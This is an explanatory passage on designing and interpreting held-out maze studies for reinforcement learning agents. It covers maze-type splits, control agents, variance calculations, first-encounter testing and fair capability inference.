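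Remembering a maze's layout, using that memory and planning a route are separate abilities, and each needs its own evidence. A successful probe supports only the claim that the agent remembers the layout. Testing whether it uses that memory requires changing or removing the memory and seeing whether the agent's choices change. Testing whether it plans requires something like the blocked route with two detours. None of these tests shows that the agent navigates well in new types of maze, which has to be judged from its scores.

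Readers disagree about which view Tolman held. Many read his 1948 paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" as explaining behaviour by what goes on inside the animal. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they distort the paper by viewing it through later psychology. Tolman's 1946 definition of an expectation, at least, referred only to which path a rat would take.

Researchers can reasonably call success in unfamiliar mazes a "skill" and keep "map" for cases where there is evidence of how the agent finds its way. Getting that evidence does not always require access to the agent's network. An experimenter can test many explanations from behaviour alone by blocking a passage, detaching a wall or withholding a goal, including in commercial models whose internal activity outsiders cannot see.

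## How should a held-out maze study be designed and its numbers read?

A researcher designing a held-out maze study should state the claim in advance, withhold many types of maze from training, and save most of them for a single final test. The study also needs baselines that show how hard each type is, including the chance baseline that the 2019 Animal-AI experiment lacked.

### The claim and the maze types

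The claim should include the agent's task, the mazes, and what the agent is compared with. An example is "When tested in new types of maze, PPO agents trained on room mazes reach food they cannot see at the start more often than a wall-following agent does." This is a claim about a way of training, so the researcher has to train several agents with different random seeds. A company that wants to use one particular agent only has to test that one.

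The same scores can support one claim well and another badly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed tests of language-model agents. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Rankings of complete agents had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84, partly because a model's position depended on its scaffold.

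The researcher then lists the ways in which mazes can differ and decides which values to withhold:

| Factor | In training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | No loops | Loops and detached walls |
| Size | 2×2 to 4×4 rooms | 6×6 rooms |
| Shape | Square | Circular |
| Appearance | Plain walls | Patterned walls |
| Goal position | Against the outer wall | Anywhere |

If a withheld maze type differs from the training mazes in only one factor, a failure points to that factor as the cause. A type that differs in all five is a stricter test, but a failure is harder to explain, so a study needs some of each. The training mazes also need varied combinations of factors. Kirk and colleagues point out that if two factors always change together in training, the agent cannot learn that they are independent. For example, an agent that has seen patterned walls only in large mazes may do badly in a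 small patterned one, even though it has seen both features before.

### Development types and final types

Researchers need three groups of maze types, because a type they use during development can no longer serve as a fair final test. With 30 types, they might train on six, use four to compare versions of the agent, and keep 20 for the final test. Assigning types to groups at random prevents them from saving the easy ones for the final test. The grid mazes that researchers have reused since 2020 can still serve as development types.

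Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows how to keep the final test separate. The agents searched for a red ball in a small grid world. They trained on 64 maps, and Reveron-Fonseca used 32 others to choose which saved version of each agent to test. The main result came from 64 more maps that no agent had seen. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the analysis before opening these maps, and the software blocks reopening them with a different analysis. A program also compared the maps and removed duplicates. All the maps came from one generator, so this was a same-distribution test, but the same procedure would work with held-out maze types.

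### Controls

Unlike an animal, an artificial agent may not know how to get around obstacles, so Beyret and colleagues provide simple training arenas where it can learn. The researcher then has to check that the agent has learned this.

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a good model for such checks in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested whether agents understand that food still exists when it is out of sight. They gave the agents 240 basic tasks, such as going around a wall, and built control versions of the main tests with much the same layout but with the food in view. For comparison, they ran several random agents and a hand-coded agent that approaches visible food and steers around walls but remembers nothing. Children aged 4 to 7 tried a selection of the tasks.

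In one test, food falls into one of several holes. In the control versions, the holes are shallow and the food stays visible. An agent trained with Dreamer-v3 on the basic and control tasks passed 70 per cent of the control versions but only 6 per cent of those in which the hole hid the food. The random agents passed 9 and 3 per cent, and the children 71 and 69 per cent. The Dreamer-v3 agent could clearly reach a hole and would go to food it could see, so hiding the food probably caused most of the difference. Some of it may be due to the agent's practice on the control versions, but the hand-coded agent had no training and still fell from 58 to 4 per cent.

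The same Dreamer-v3 agent passed 18 per cent of the basic tasks, while the random agents passed 34 per cent. Another agent, trained with Dreamer-v3 on the basic tasks alone, passed 80 per cent. The extra training seems to have damaged the first agent's basic abilities, so researchers should run the basic tests on the final version of an agent.

A maze study can use the same controls. The matched control for a circular maze could keep the same walls but put the food in view from the start. Running a wall-following program would show how many of the mazes an agent can solve without remembering anything.

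The study also needs an agent trained on each withheld type, to separate difficulty from novelty. Suppose the main agent succeeds in 50 per cent of circular mazes, an otherwise identical agent trained on circular mazes succeeds in 80 per cent, and random movement succeeds in 20 per cent. Of the main agent's 50-point shortfall from a perfect score, 20 points remain even with practice on the type, and practice would remove the other 30. The main agent also achieved

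(50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 50 per cent

of the improvement over chance that practice on the type can produce. This calculation is useful only if the second agent has learned its own type properly.

A claim that memory helps an agent also needs a comparison with a memoryless agent that receives the number of steps taken so far. In Reveron-Fonseca's final test, an agent with memory found the ball in 95 per cent of attempts, while one of the same size without memory found it in 65 per cent. The memoryless agent reached 92 per cent when it was also given the step count, so most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from tracking time. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with each step, so the same view was worth less late in an episode. Without the step count, the memoryless agent probably learned from poor estimates of what each view was worth. Animal-AI also has a time limit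 and a penalty for each step, so the same thing could happen there.

### Two algorithms and two training sets

To compare both algorithms and training mazes, a researcher should train every algorithm on every training set, as Godin-Dubois and colleagues did in *AMaze*. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues did the same with PPO and Dreamer-v3. These are four of their agents' success rates in the control version of the test with holes:

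| Algorithm | Trained on basic tasks | Trained on basic and control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 28% | 37% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 44% | 70% |

The larger training set added 8 points for PPO and 26 for Dreamer-v3, so a single figure for the benefit of the extra tasks would be misleading.

The table does not show conclusively why the benefit differed, because the agents with the larger training set also trained for eight million steps instead of two million, and each cell contains only one agent. A maze study should train every agent for the same number of steps and include several agents in each cell.

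### Four types or twenty

For a claim about new types of maze, the number of types in the test matters more than the number of episodes. Reveron-Fonseca gives a formula for the uncertainty in an average score over several maps, and it works equally well for types. With T types, S training seeds, and E episodes for each combination of seed and type, the variance of the average is

σ²(type)/T + σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × type)/(S × T) + σ²(episode)/(S × T × E).

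The first term reflects how some types are harder than others for every agent. The second reflects training runs that turn out better or worse overall, and the third, runs that do unusually well or badly on a particular type. The last is luck in individual episodes.

Take an invented example in which agents succeed in half of all episodes on average. The standard deviation is 20 percentage points between types, 6 between seeds and 10 for the combination of the two. Since each episode is a success or a failure, these figures imply a variance of about 2,000 for a single episode. With 4 types, 5 seeds and 100 episodes per combination, the variance of the average is

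400/4 + 36/5 + 100/20 + 2,000/2,000 = 113.2.

Its square root is 10.6, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 10.6 ≈ 21 points. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. Other designs give these margins:

| Types | Seeds | Episodes per combination | Total episodes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | ±21 points |
| 4 | 5 | 10,000 | 200,000 | ±21 points |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 8,000 | ±20 points |
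| 20 | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | ±11 points |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | ±9 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes barely changes the margin, while spreading the original 2,000 episodes over 20 types halves it. The advantage of using more types is larger than the table shows, because the table assumes that the researcher knows how much types vary. With four types, the researcher has to estimate this variation from four scores, and the added uncertainty widens the margin from ±21 to more than ±30 percentage points. If the measured average is 50 per cent, the true average could then be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 20 types and 5 seeds, the margin stays at about ±11 points.

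The same problem appeared in Reveron-Fonseca's data, even with 64 test maps. The memoryless agents' success varied so much between maps that this variation alone adds about ±7 points of uncertainty to any estimate for new maps, and training more agents would not reduce it. Hardy and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety, estimating that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

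These margins apply only to maze types like those in the test. If all 20 types are square mazes with different numbers of rooms, the result is little evidence of performance in circular mazes. A claim about one type does need many episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives a margin of about ±30 points for 10 episodes on a task with a success rate near 50 per cent, and ±10 points for 100.

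When two agents face the same maze types, some of the uncertainty in comparing them cancels out. *From one environment to many* (2019) explains this with two varieties of wheat. If wetter ground helps both equally, the difference between them stays the same, but if it helps one more, the difference changes. Similarly, a maze type that is equally hard for both agents doesn't affect the comparison, but a type that suits one agent better does.

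Four maze types are too few to establish such a difference with a simple test that counts how many types favour each agent. *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models* (2026) compares methods on ten tasks with 432 episodes, and averages the results within each task before comparing them. If two methods are equally good, each task is as likely to favour one as the other, so the probability that all ten favour the first is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With four maze types, the probability that all four favour the first is 1/2⁴, or about 6 per cent. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the test cannot reach that threshold even when one agent does better on all four types, however many episodes are run.

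Claims about a training method still require multiple seeds. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds of agent on a fixed set of maps takes 11 pairs of training runs, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 43. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task was much less reliable. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with different random numbers, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

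### Test return and the generalisation gap

A report should give both the return on withheld types and the generalisation gap, because the two can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A's average return is 1.8 in training and 1.1 on withheld types, while agent B's is 1.2 and 1.0. Agent A does better on the withheld types, but its gap is 0.7, compared with only 0.2 for agent B.

Kirk and colleagues argue that someone choosing an agent for a new setting might reasonably prefer one like B, because its training performance better predicts how it will perform there. They would use the gap to choose between agents with similar test returns, or when predictability matters most. A researcher can shrink the gap just by making an agent perform worse in training. Publishing the training return as well lets readers see whether this has happened.

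### The first encounter

If an agent stops learning before the test and loses its memory after every episode, each test episode counts as a first presentation, even if the agent remembers what it has seen within the episode.

An agent that keeps its memory or written notes between episodes can encounter each type of maze for the first time only once. The researcher should therefore start each type with a fresh copy of the trained agent, so that experience with one type can't help with the next. To observe more first encounters with circular mazes, for example, the researcher can run as many fresh copies as the study needs, each in a different circular maze.

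A study should report success rates for first and later episodes separately, because a combined average can't distinguish the skill an agent brings to the test from what it learns during it. An agent that learns quickly during the test might succeed in 20 per cent of first episodes and 70 per cent of the next nine, which averages 65 per cent over all ten. Another agent might succeed 65 per cent of the time from the start and have the same average, despite bringing more skill to the test. The later episodes should use new configurations of the same type, because otherwise the agent may only be remembering a route.

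### Who decides what a type is?

One objection is that a researcher who treats each room count as a separate type could claim 20 types where another would see one. Publishing the generators and the value of each factor helps, because readers can then regroup the mazes and recalculate the results.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe each test by what it demands of the agent. For 69 simple tests from the Animal-AI Olympics, they recorded the food's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind. They then used the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how well each of 68 entrants could see and move around.

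The model uses one probability that an agent sees the food well enough and another that it reaches the food. Each rises with the agent's ability and falls with the demands of the test. The two are multiplied because the agent needs both, so 0.9 for sight and 0.5 for movement give a 45 per cent chance of success, before allowing for noise. An agent that fails mainly when the food is small probably has poor sight, and one that fails mainly when the food is far away probably has trouble reaching it.

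To check the method, Burden and colleagues withheld a fifth of the tests and predicted their results. For entrants that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of tests, the model's predictions were better than those based on the entrant's overall pass rate. This suggests a way to choose between descriptions of a maze. If the number of dead ends predicts success in unseen mazes better than the label "circular" does, it is the more useful description.

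The method still depends on which features the researcher records. In a second check, one team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from the agents' results on tests with hidden food. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to where the food was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that could find hidden food only in tasks with cups, because the model did not include task type. A similar model for mazes could mistake a wall-follower for a skilled navigator unless the researcher recorded which walls were detached.

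### Impossible tests and unfair ones

No agent can transfer to every maze. For any agent that follows a fixed rule within a time limit, an experimenter can usually build a large enough maze and place the food where the agent will not reach it in time. This rules out claims of universal navigation skill, but not claims about a stated range of maze types. An experimenter who knows how the agent behaves can also choose mazes that make it fail, which is a reason to choose the final maze types before seeing its behavior.

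An agent may also fail because the test is unfair. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both denying an ability a system has and crediting it with one it lacks. Early experiments on dogs led to the first mistake. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. The dogs often failed to find it, which suggested that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later research showed that the container distracted them, and other tests now suggest that they can.

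Their example of the second mistake is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to cues its owner gave unknowingly. In a maze, a lamp behind the food or a goal always in the same corner could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

Researchers should check a low score as carefully as a high one. If an agent fails in circular mazes, its camera may be too coarse to show a narrow opening, or its turns may be too large to line up with one. The researcher can increase the camera's resolution or allow smaller turns and see whether the agent succeeds. The researcher should run these checks on the development maze types and apply any change to every agent in the comparison. If a fault appears only in the final test, the researcher should report the original result and test the corrected version on unused maze types.
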